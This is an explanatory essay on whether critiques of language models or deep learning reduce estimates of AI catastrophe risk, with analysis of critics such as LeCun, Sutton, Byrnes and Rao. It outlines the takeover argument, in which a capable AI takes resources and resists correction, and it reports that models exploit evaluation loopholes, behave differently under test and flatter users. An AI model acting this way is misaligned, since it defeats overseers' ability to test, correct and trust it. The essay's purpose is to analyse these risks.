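# Whether doubts about language models or deep learning lower the risk of AI catastrophe

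## The question and the terms it needs

Many people think an AI catastrophe is unlikely because of the limits they see in current technology. Today's leading AI systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These critics think language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. They also think a catastrophe would require something like AGI, so they conclude that the risk is remote. A paradigm critique is an argument that a given family of AI methods cannot lead to AGI. Such a critique may well be right about the technology, but how much it should lower estimates of the danger is a separate question, which people often settle too quickly.

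The economics blogger Noah Smith made an early version of this argument in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023). He argued that language models only talk, and only when a human prompts them, so they have no plausible way to end humanity, though he granted that AGI might exist one day and "might indeed kill us all". The computer scientist Cal Newport reasoned similarly in September 2026, after employees of the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI could kill everyone. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argued that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI too capable for people to control, and that the public should fear "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the AI companies.

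### The inference, step by step

The full inference is that this method will not produce AGI, so AGI will not come soon, so AI is not dangerous. Each of these claims needs its own support.

Critics focus mostly on the claim about the method, which many people accept. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called it "more or less consensus" that scaling language models will not lead to AGI, though this is one newsletter's impression, not a survey.

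Doubts about language models support "not soon" only if combined with a claim about every other method, including those nobody has invented yet. Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*: even if language models can never be AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is far off, because that depends on how much of a new paradigm AGI needs. Newport thinks superintelligence is many key innovations away, if it is possible at all, but that leaves the date open. Under an earlier Newport essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a commenter named Steven, a safety researcher who shares the doubts about language models, asked him to choose among three positions: superintelligence is impossible; it is possible but, with overwhelming confidence, more than twenty years off; or it might or might not come within twenty years. Only the first two would justify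 ignoring the subject, since people routinely plan twenty years ahead for their retirement or for infrastructure.

Going from "not soon" to "not dangerous" also requires a reason, such as that a later AGI would be safer or that people would use the extra time well. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who himself doubts that language models will lead to AGI, complained in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that critics tend to leave this reason out. One of his examples is Sarah Constantin's post "Why I am not an AI doomer", which he thought should have had a different title. Constantin accepts that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone, and that preventing this is technically difficult. She denies only that it will happen soon and by scaling language models.

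Some critics do offer a further reason. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, called language models a dead end in February 2026 and said that AGI was still years away, according to the Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. In Seoul that October, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. He argued, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule, and that proper safety standards can make AI development safer than building jet aircraft. This argument does not depend on language models failing, so he could still make it if they led to AGI. His other remark, that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, concerns only the present. A study from the universities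 of Bath and Darmstadt makes the same jump from present systems to future ones. According to GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?*, the researchers found that ChatGPT cannot acquire new skills without humans and concluded that AI poses no existential risk.

### How a language model comes about

In machine learning, a program picks up patterns from data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large set of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on a result. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first layers of an image network may come to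 detect edges and the deeper ones faces, though nobody programmed either.

The weights come from gradient descent. Training starts with random numbers, and at that stage the output is useless: the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown shows a digit-recognising network that receives a handwritten 3 and returns a mess. A cost function, or loss, expresses the size of the error as a single number L. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce L, and the training program changes every weight slightly in that direction:

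new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times. *Gradient Descent*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, compares the procedure to a hiker who cannot see beyond her feet and gets home by always stepping downhill. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the layout of the network, but the procedure sets the final weights, which engineers mostly cannot interpret.

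Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network processes a huge collection of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce this loss, which pushes it towards predicting what people wrote. Learning behaviour this way is called imitative learning.

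Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training, as part of what developers call post-training. The model produces whole answers or carries out tasks, human raters or automatic checks (such as whether a program passes its tests) score the results, and the weights change so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This stage rewards success rather than resemblance to human text, so critics who call current systems mere text predictors are describing only pre-training. Newport, in a passage quoted in A Learning Day's *What if AI doesn’t get much better than this?* (2025), compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. That may understate the importance of post-training, since according to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from it and from extra computing power at the time of use.

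Language models are therefore one of several products of deep learning. Others include image generators and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. The specific methods behind today's chatbots are recent. Alexander's list of landmarks dates neural networks to the 1950s, modern deep learning to about 2010, the transformer (the network design that most language models share) to 2017, and the use of reinforcement learning from human feedback in chatbots to 2022. A critic can object to only the latest of these steps or to all of them, and the breadth of the objection, or its level, matters a good deal for the risk.

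### Catastrophe, conditional risk and horizon

An estimate of risk means little unless the forecaster defines the outcome. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares answers from 1,321 AI researchers and 241 language models about the probability of "extinction or similar disempowerment" from AI. That phrase is a workable definition of catastrophe. It includes a future where people survive but have lost any say over what happens, and it excludes fraud, unemployment and most cyberattacks, however costly. In the literature, the usual route to catastrophe is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

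Risk optimism is the view that the probability of such a catastrophe is low. LeCun is a risk optimist who is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Byrnes has similar doubts about language models but is not a risk optimist. Someone else might expect AGI from language models within a few years and still be a risk optimist, because they think such systems will be easy to control.

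Two further terms help separate timing from danger. The horizon of an estimate is the date by which it counts a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), gave his own estimate as ">10% within the next decade" in a post that Newport (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, so his horizon is about 2036. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives by a stated path.

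An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, puts the conditional risk at 20%, and for simplicity assumes that any catastrophe follows at once. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2036 is then 10%. If a critic persuades her that language models are a dead end, and she cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to 10%, that estimate drops to 2%. But her conditional risk is still 20%. If she thinks AGI is nearly certain by 2100, her estimate of the risk by 2100 is also still close to 20%, unless the critic has given her a reason to expect a later or different AGI to be safer.

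### Two kinds of argument for the danger

The general risk argument does not depend on how anyone builds the AI. In outline:

1. People will build systems that pursue goals over long periods, and do so more competently than humans can.
2. Competence does not bring good goals with it. A very capable system could aim at almost anything (the orthogonality thesis), and nobody knows how to specify human values fully or to guarantee that a system adopts them.
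3. Whatever its goal, a system will usually get further with more resources, and if nobody switches it off or changes the goal. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.
4. A system more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would therefore tend to take resources and resist correction, and people would be unable to stop it.

This involves no malice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's originators, compares humanity to an ant heap on a building site, where the builders have nothing against the ants but want to build a skyscraper.

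The argument also predates the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned in 2014 of systems that would outsmart financial markets and develop weapons people could not understand.

A paradigm critique of language models bears mainly on when people will be able to build the systems in the first premise. Newport challenges this premise by objecting that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone would create a superintelligence, which he compares to lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The objection is fair against anyone who calls superintelligence imminent, but it is weaker against a conditional argument. Steven's reply in the comments seems right that talks about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts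 were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus.

Other critics dispute the later premises. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that orthogonality and instrumental convergence do not apply to real-world intelligence because of the frame problem, roughly the difficulty of computing which of countless facts are relevant to an action. If that is correct, the risk is lower for any computer program, not just language models. This objection therefore differs from a paradigm critique, and doubts about language models neither strengthen nor weaken it.

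The other kind of argument starts from the behaviour of existing models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could hide dangerous abilities. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a 2025 paper that disputes the existential-risk thesis, interprets models' tendency to flatter users as a sign of excessive deference to people rather than a drive for power. Both findings are paradigm-bound evidence, because their relevance depends on future AI resembling today's. A critic who expects AGI to come from something quite unlike a language model therefore has the same reason to discount the reassuring findings as the alarming ones.

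Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out the pessimistic case, distinguish between the two kinds of argument. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they say it is unclear whether language models can reach superintelligence, and that other approaches may reach it soon if language models do not. They wrote the book "to warn people about superintelligence," so proof that language models will stall would not refute their main warning. They discuss language models because that approach currently works, and because studying the models shows how little anyone understands them.

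Their case still depends partly on the technology, though. *Why does gradient descent matter?* traces the book's detailed picture of disaster to the way engineers now give an AI new abilities. A simple optimiser adjusts a hundred billion numbers by trial and error until something mostly works, and no engineer chooses the solution. Any large network trained by gradient descent would share that feature. The detailed picture could therefore still hold if language models failed, but it would need new support if AGI came from outside deep learning.

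### The claim under test

This suggests that, more generally, doubts about language models are mainly reasons to expect dangerous AI later, and that only doubts about deep learning as a whole could undercut the risk arguments that rest on current alignment research. This claim is plausible, but it could be wrong for several reasons. Much of the alignment evidence may be specific to language models, in which case doubts about them alone would weaken it. The method that replaces language models could be safer or more dangerous. A delay might also lower the risk if people use the time well.

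Testing the claim on a particular critic starts with several questions. Which methods does the critique rule out? Does it deny that AI will have the ability, or that it will have goals? What does the critic expect to lead to AGI instead, and would that be easier or harder to align? Which alignment evidence would still apply, and what would remain of the case for danger without deep learning? About how long would the delay be, and what is it worth? The final step is to add the danger from systems that fall short of AGI and recalculate the risk for each development path, meaning each family of methods by which AGI might first arrive.

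## Find out which methods the critique rules out

A critic who calls language models a dead end may mean that developers need a better training method, or that they will have to give up neural networks altogether. These claims have very different implications for when AGI might arrive and which safety research would apply to it. Critics often leave it unclear which claim they are making, so it helps to establish that first.

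### Six levels

The table lists six levels of critique, from narrowest to broadest. Each has a test sentence that a critic at that level would accept but someone with only a narrower critique could reject.

| Level | What the critic rules out | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models made larger | The current design and training recipe with more data, more weights and more computing power | "More of the same will not produce AGI." |
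| Any next-token language model | Any network that gets its abilities mainly from predicting the next token, whatever its internal design | "Even with a better network design, next-token prediction will not produce AGI." |
| Any model trained mainly on text | Any system that learns mostly from text, including one that reinforcement learning then changes a great deal | "Even with heavy reinforcement learning, a system that knows the world mostly through text will not become AGI." |
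| Deep learning | Any many-layered network that learns by gradient descent, from any kind of data | "Even if it learns from video or by acting in the world, a deep network will not become AGI." |
| All gradient-trained networks | Deep networks, and also shallow or more brain-like ones if gradient descent sets their weights | "Even in a network quite unlike today's, gradient descent will not produce AGI." |
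| Any learning system on a computer | Every program that improves through data or experience, by any procedure | "Even without gradient descent, no computer program will learn its way to AGI." |

If no deep network can become AGI, then no language model can either, because language models are deep networks, but other deep networks might still become AGI even if language models can't. So no one can consistently be more confident that deep learning as a whole will fall short than that language models will. But someone could be 90% sure that larger versions of today's language models will fall short and only 10% sure that deep learning as a whole will.

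An observed failure supports a critique of a whole family of methods only if all of those methods share the cause of the failure. For example, chatbots long had trouble counting the letters in a word, largely because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. That is a reason to change the input format, but it gives little reason to doubt gradient descent.

### Ask for the smallest change

The simplest way to find a critic's level is to ask what smallest change to the system would make them drop the objection. If the answer is a new training trick, the critique applies only to larger versions of today's models. If the system would have to learn from cameras and robots, the critic is objecting to training on text. If only a separate component for logic would satisfy them, they doubt that deep learning is enough by itself. If they say no change would help, they are probably objecting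 to computers in general.

According to Steven Byrnes's *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Venkatesh Rao claims in his essay "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism" that a language model trained on internet data will not be a powerful agent, but an AI trained with a robot body could be. Adding a body is therefore the smallest change that would escape Rao's critique, so the critique applies to models trained mainly on text. Byrnes doubts that a literal body is necessary, but he is willing to grant it for the sake of argument, because people would then obviously build AIs with bodies sooner or later. He complains that Rao treats the need for a body as the end of the discussion, when it only raises the question of whether such an AI would be dangerous.

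Some critics can't name any change, or say only that the field needs new ideas. A new idea might be a modest addition to a language model, so this shouldn't be read as a rejection of deep learning. Until they say more, it is safest to assume they mean the narrowest level of critique that fits their words.

Four well-known critics sit at roughly these levels:

- Yann LeCun rules out models trained mainly on text, but expects deep learning in another form to succeed.
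- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also belongs at the text level, because he objects to learning by imitating people.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, rules out deep learning on its own, though he would keep it as one component.
- François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, likewise rules out deep learning on its own and would keep it as a component.

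None of the four rules out every learning system on a computer. The position Marcus and Chollet share is also easy to exaggerate, because a person can think deep learning is insufficient by itself and still expect the first AGI to contain a large deep network.

Broad critiques are harder to support than narrow ones. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini describes an analogy in which people keep building taller towers to reach the moon, and eventually realise that they need a rocket. Critics could use this analogy against almost any set of methods, narrow or broad. The history of AI gives it some support. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Researchers later hoped to succeed with expert systems, which were programs built on symbolic reasoning. Those failed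 too, so deep neural networks might also fail.

Carlini once believed this himself. He objects that known physical laws limit the tower, whereas nobody has found a comparable law for neural networks. The analogy therefore illustrates what a limit would look like without showing that there is one. The history also gives little reason to expect a long wait, since each of those disappointments ended with researchers moving on to another method.

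### Byrnes's families of algorithms

Byrnes made a similar division in 2023. His diagram sorts the algorithms that might eventually produce "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world, into six families labelled A to F. A and B are language models. C is a broader category, which he says includes lots of possibilities that have never occurred to him. D and E lie outside C. Byrnes considers E the most likely and notes that human brains have neural networks that are not "deep", which suggests that E includes such networks. He gives F negligible weight.

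Byrnes defines an "LLM plateau-ist" (LLM stands for large language model) as someone who thinks that A and B, and usually also C, will plateau before they reach transformative AI. Because of the "usually", two people can both accept the label while one still expects something in C to succeed. Byrnes puts low weight on all three families, but he is nervous about confidently dismissing C because it is so broad.

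A weaker version, given in a footnote, requires only that progress in language models slow so much that another method produces transformative AI first. Someone could accept this and still expect transformative AI fairly soon.

Byrnes gives two main reasons for being a plateau-ist. Some people have a theory of what transformative AI requires and think language models are not built to provide it. Others extrapolate from the models' present abilities and conclude that the world will run out of data or computing power before the models become transformative. A shortage of data would not stop a method that learns from much less of it. Byrnes thinks that with better algorithms, the scale of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model in 2023) or even much less would be plenty, so even a shortage of computing power might not rule out other methods.

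His views on policy also depend on the family. In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause in training the largest models. Byrnes thought a pause was probably good if transformative AI would come from A or B, maybe good if it would come from C, and probably counterproductive otherwise. Outside C, the main thing still missing is better algorithms, and he guessed that researchers who could not scale up their models would work on algorithms instead.

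Byrnes works on the safety of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how the world behaves and uses that knowledge to choose actions that earn reward. Such a system could belong to family C, D or E, but he thinks it makes little difference to safety which one. The breadth of a critique is therefore an imperfect guide to how dangerous the remaining options are.

### Three claims that sound like one

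A commenter under the post thought that even "language models or not" was too coarse a question, and listed three positions with quite different implications:

1. The current transformer language model, made bigger, will never achieve AGI.
2. A transformer will never achieve AGI if its training objective is to model language, but one trained on other kinds of data or with other objectives will.
3. Language models can achieve AGI, but not as transformers: they need a different architecture or a different way of training.

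The commenter's distinction is useful because the last two positions blame different things. If the problem is what the network learns to do, developers could keep the transformer and change the training, whereas if the problem is the transformer, they could replace it and still build a language model. Neither position is a broader version of the other, so the six levels, which are based on training method and data, cannot capture every disagreement. Critics asked about the smallest change should therefore specify which part of the system has to change.

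Another commenter replied that he more or less believed all three negative claims, but he warned against concluding that AGI is a long way off. He said he feared that various people already know most of what AGI needs. So someone can reject the present models, their training objective and their architecture and still worry about the near future.

The meaning of "language model" has also changed since 2023. That year, Byrnes argued in the comments that dangerous abilities would require reinforcement learning, and that the kind used in chatbots did not count because it was just a final adjustment. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. In June 2026, a reader complained that whenever Byrnes doubted language models, it took work to figure out whether he was including models trained on huge numbers of such tasks. He replied that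 he was, because the term had come to cover this training.

Byrnes's doubts now cover a broader class of systems than the phrase "language models" suggested in 2023. The position is coherent, but an old quotation about "language models" may not apply to current ones, so the date of a critique matters almost as much as its wording.

### Why rising scores do not refute Byrnes

In June 2026 Byrnes added a correction to the post. He basically stood by the argument but called the word "plateau" a poor choice. He drew a comparison with chess engines, which show no sign of a plateau but which nobody expects to take over the world. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16, from 2023.

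What he should have said, according to the correction, is that language models might or might not keep improving at some things but will always be bad at certain others, and that those others are important enough to keep the models from ever becoming transformative. Whether this looks like a plateau depends on the test. Byrnes imagines one that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. If c is an engine's score on the chess and t its score on the trivia, its total is:

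(c + t) / 2

An engine that can't answer any trivia questions has t = 0, so its total can rise towards 50% but no further. On a test of chess alone, its score would rise to 100%.

This changes what counts as evidence against him. If he were predicting a general slowdown, steadily rising benchmark scores would be strong evidence against him. On the corrected version, they count against him only if the benchmarks measure the abilities that he thinks language models will always lack. Stalled scores would also do little to support him unless the benchmark measured one of those abilities.

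The correction makes Byrnes's position clearer but also harder to test. He has not published his full case against language models because he worries that an accurate account of what they lack would help people build dangerous AI sooner. That is consistent with his other views, but it leaves outsiders unable to check much of the argument. He has made at least one fairly specific prediction, that language models will always be worse than people at the kind of research needed to invent a new AI paradigm. A language model that did this research as well as the best human researchers would count against his view in a way that higher scores on familiar tests would not.

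This defence doesn't automatically work for other critics. A critic who said that progress was about to stop made a different prediction, and rising scores are relevant to it.

### What the survey of AI researchers supports

The most popular evidence for a paradigm critique is probably the claim that about three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. The figure comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a long-established society of AI researchers. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report, and AAAI also surveyed its wider community on the same topics.

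The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students; 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research environment. Calling them "AI experts" is therefore slightly generous. Participation was voluntary, so they may not be typical even of AAAI's own community. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer (slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example), so the AGI result may be based on fewer than 475 people.

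According to the report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. This supports a critique of today's models made larger. It doesn't clearly support a broader critique, because although "current AI approaches" includes more than language models, respondents were judging what happens if developers scale those approaches up, not what happens if they also change them. A researcher who expected AGI within five years from a language model with one important addition could honestly have answered "very unlikely", as could a researcher who thinks that no computer will ever be intelligent.

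AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the respondents were judging the approaches that were "current" then. Anyone who cites the figure against the models of late 2026 has to assume that the changes since then count only as scaling.

AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, and 24.8% said at least 75%. If these are percentages of the 55% or so who took the reasoning questions, the majority is roughly 160 people. Their answer suggests they doubt that deep learning is enough on its own. But they weren't predicting that AGI will do without deep networks, since their answer leaves room for those networks to do up to half of the work.

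### How a narrow finding becomes a broad one

The main error in this area is to cite support for a narrow claim as if it supported a broad one, and coverage of the survey figure shows how this happens. In a short forum post, Van der Weij kept close to the original wording and wrote of "scaling current approaches". TechSpot was also about right in reporting doubts about "adding more computing power and data to current AI models". But The Decoder's headline was about researchers' scepticism that language models would achieve AGI. Leaving out scaling turned a doubt about making models larger into a doubt about a whole type of model.

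Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went further, reporting that according to "a panel of hundreds" the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way". The panel had 24 members; the hundreds were survey respondents. More importantly, calling the path wrong suggests that researchers must start again, while those who doubt that scaling is sufficient may think the path is right but incomplete. AAAI's report partly encourages this reading, since it presents the 76% as a sign of doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms" are sufficient.

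A list of weaknesses can mislead in the same way. The Decoder describes the panel's view that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory of events that people have. Critics at any of the six levels could accept the whole list, and it doesn't show which of them is right. One might expect developers to add a better memory to a language model, while another thinks continuous learning requires a completely different design.

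The error usually shows in the wording. Qualifiers such as "scaling", "current" and "alone" appear in the evidence but not in the conclusion, which refers to "AI" or "this technology" instead. "Unlikely" may also become "cannot". One way to catch this is to write the method named in the evidence next to the one named in the conclusion. In Newport's 2026 essay, the evidence is about scaled-up language models, but the title calls superintelligence itself a fairy tale.

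The survey's respondents also did not endorse the inference from "scaling will fail" to "AI is safe". Van der Weij notes that 77% of them prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. TechSpot quotes Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, criticising the "vast investments in scaling", but he has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

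## Separate doubts about ability from doubts about goals

Two critics can dismiss the same method for different reasons, and those reasons, if correct, rule out different catastrophes. One critic may think a language model will never be good enough at the things that would make it dangerous. The other may think it could become good at almost anything but will never have goals.

Critics can argue that a method cannot reach the necessary competence, which is a capability-level critique, or that it will not produce systems that pursue their own goals over time, which is an agency-level critique. The blog Deep Dish illustrates the difference with an old pocket calculator, which solves problems but does nothing until a human gives it a task. By the blog's definitions, ChatGPT is very intelligent because it solves a broad range of problems, but like the calculator, it lacks agency.

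Many critics mix doubts about ability with doubts about goals. In 2023, for example, Noah Smith questioned language models' abilities when he wrote that they only talk, and their agency when he added that they talk only if a human prompts them.

### The four combinations

A system may be competent or not, and it may pursue goals or not. The table shows which catastrophes each combination allows. Catastrophe still means extinction or similar disempowerment.

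| The system | Takeover by the system itself | Catastrophic misuse by people |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, pursues goals | Possible, if its goals conflict with people's | Possible, if it obeys the wrong people |
| Competent, pursues no goals | No, because it has nothing to take over for | Possible |
| Pursues goals, but not competent enough | It may try, but people can stop it | Unlikely, because it adds little to what its users can already do |
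| Neither | No | No |

A misaligned system would need both competence and goals of its own to take over, but misuse requires only competence because the user supplies the goal. That goal could be an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or permanent rule over a population that no longer has any say. A perfectly obedient AI would be very useful to someone seeking that kind of rule.

"Competent enough" means competent enough to cause a catastrophe, which may take less than AGI. Byrnes admitted this difficulty in the comments under his 2023 post. He was confident that language models are not the most powerful kind of AI possible, but he had only recently considered that they might still be powerful enough to overthrow humanity. He thought they were not, but he was less confident about that. Critics who doubt a method's ability therefore have to say what ability a catastrophe would require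 and why the method can't produce it.

Ability and goals are also hard to separate in practice. A system that works on a task for ten hours has to plan, notice when something has failed and try another way, which looks a lot like pursuing a goal. The longer the tasks a system can finish, the harder it is to describe it as competent but without goals.

### Is the missing agency impossible, or only absent so far?

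An agency-level critique could mean that machines will never pursue goals or that today's machines don't yet. Only the first claim would rule out a takeover permanently. Three well-known arguments look similar but differ in which of these claims they support.

Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, comes closest to saying that dangerous agency is impossible. He objects to people who take a human trait such as intelligence or intention, imagine a "super" version of it and then fear the result. He considers this meaningless unless there is something it is like to be the system, a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He argues that a child develops such experience because it senses an actual world, which divides naturally into the child and everything else. In his view, text and images scraped from the internet lack this structure, so a model trained on them can have at best a dreamlike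 experience, however large it gets. He is also unimpressed by machines that think many moves ahead, since a printed bus timetable arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead.

Rao leaves open the possibility that a computer could have the right sort of experience. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. He also finds it "much more promising" to put an AI in a robot body, or to structure its training in some other way. But he thinks this is about as likely to lead to an alignment problem distinct from ordinary engineering as we are to discover that ghosts are real. His conclusion depends on that estimate, and the essay gives little argument for it.

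Byrnes suspects that an AI needs much less than a body. In a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he says that it probably needs some actions it can take, but these could be as dull as opening a document at a particular page. But his main reply to Rao is that people will build AIs with bodies anyway, which doesn't settle whether those AIs would be dangerous.

A reader under Rao's essay pressed the same point by offering him three ways out: nobody will ever build such an AI, it won't want to crush humanity, or it won't be able to. Rao replied that making such an AI safe would be normal engineering, at worst like dealing with sharks or the Covid virus. He also thought that extra computing power brings less and less extra agency, and that humans may already be close to the limit. This does answer Byrnes, but it is a capability-level claim about every possible machine, and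 it would be just as true or false if language models had never existed. (The Covid virus is also an odd choice of reassurance.)

Sarah Constantin's "Why I am not an AI doomer", from April 2023, disputed only when and how a deadly AGI would arrive. A short notice of the essay, *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, says that she expected AGI with agency to take more than ten years. It also lists the question of whether current research would give AIs goals that survive a change in how they understand the world. For example, suppose a system has the goal of keeping a patient healthy and has learned to recognise health from a medical chart. If it then discovers that it can edit the chart, its goal survives only if it still refers to the patient. Otherwise, the system might edit the chart and stop there, which would be bad for the patient but would not be a takeover.

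In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin says she no longer stands by the essay as written and now expects the industry to eventually create minds as fully intelligent as ours. She still thinks there is something special about agency, that an AI would need it to protect itself or gather resources reliably, and that no model had it yet at the time of writing.

She changed her mind mostly because of what investors and engineers were doing. She had thought that nobody would pay to train robots while chatbots made easier money, and that researchers who departed from the prevailing methods would ruin their careers. She had also assumed that anyone insightful enough to get beyond scaling would see that building a superintelligence was a terrible idea. Then the robot company Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and she met capable people who did want to build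 "true" AGI.

Her old position contained a reasonable objection to Byrnes, that many valuable and feasible things never get built. Her examples include widespread nuclear power and a serious effort at molecular nanotechnology. She now thinks that with enough money at stake, people will eventually do the difficult thing unless someone prohibits it by force. That seems right about AI, where the sums are enormous, but the timing remains uncertain, and her exception for prohibition matters.

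Richard Sutton makes the most direct argument. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that language models don't have one. When Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token, Sutton answered that this isn't a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence the tokens being predicted. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, he said the reward makes some actions actually better than others.

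This is a fair description of pre-training, but it fits the later stages of training less well. Patel pointed out that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton conceded that in mathematics models can have the goal of finding the proof, and that they "are in some way given that goal". He thought the physical world was different because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience. His concession is significant because developers now train models on many other tasks in much the same way.

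A training objective also doesn't determine what the trained network will do. One commenter under Byrnes's post, who also doubts that language models can reach AGI, thought a large enough one might conceivably contain a generally intelligent optimiser, but was unsure how likely this was.

Sutton doesn't doubt that machines can have goals. When Patel spoke of a "future" agent that learns continually, Sutton interrupted to say that such agents already exist. He has also cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build better ones. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the two founders, the stated target is a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton says that a machine that learns from experience could live entirely on the internet, and that once one intelligent robot has learned something, people can copy it instead of training the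 next from scratch. Byrnes predicted that somebody would build the missing ingredient, and Sutton, one of the critics, is trying to do so.

So if Sutton and Constantin are right about language models, a language model is less likely to take over, but the risk of a takeover by some later system is no lower. Rao thinks the later system would also be safe, but his reason has little to do with language models.

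### Testing doubts about ability

If a critic says that language models can't do long or unfamiliar work, it is possible to check, and two measurements are especially useful.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. It records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then sees which ones the model completes. A model's 50% time horizon (nothing to do with the horizon of a risk estimate) is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of this form:

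p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of four hours would complete a twelve-hour task a quarter of the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. The 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 214 and 320 minutes. It also reported that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the growth since GPT-4.

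In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Until METR has longer tasks, it can't tell whether progress beyond that point has continued, slowed or sped up, so readers can neither treat the lack of higher figures as a sign of a plateau nor simply extend the curve. Even for measurements below 16 hours, succeeding half the time is a modest standard, and finishing a day's work on a well-defined software task falls far short of running a company for a year.

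ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series François Chollet began, measures how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. It puts the player into small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI model scored 0.50% when *ARC-AGI-3* came out in March 2026. The foundation later reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% for OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

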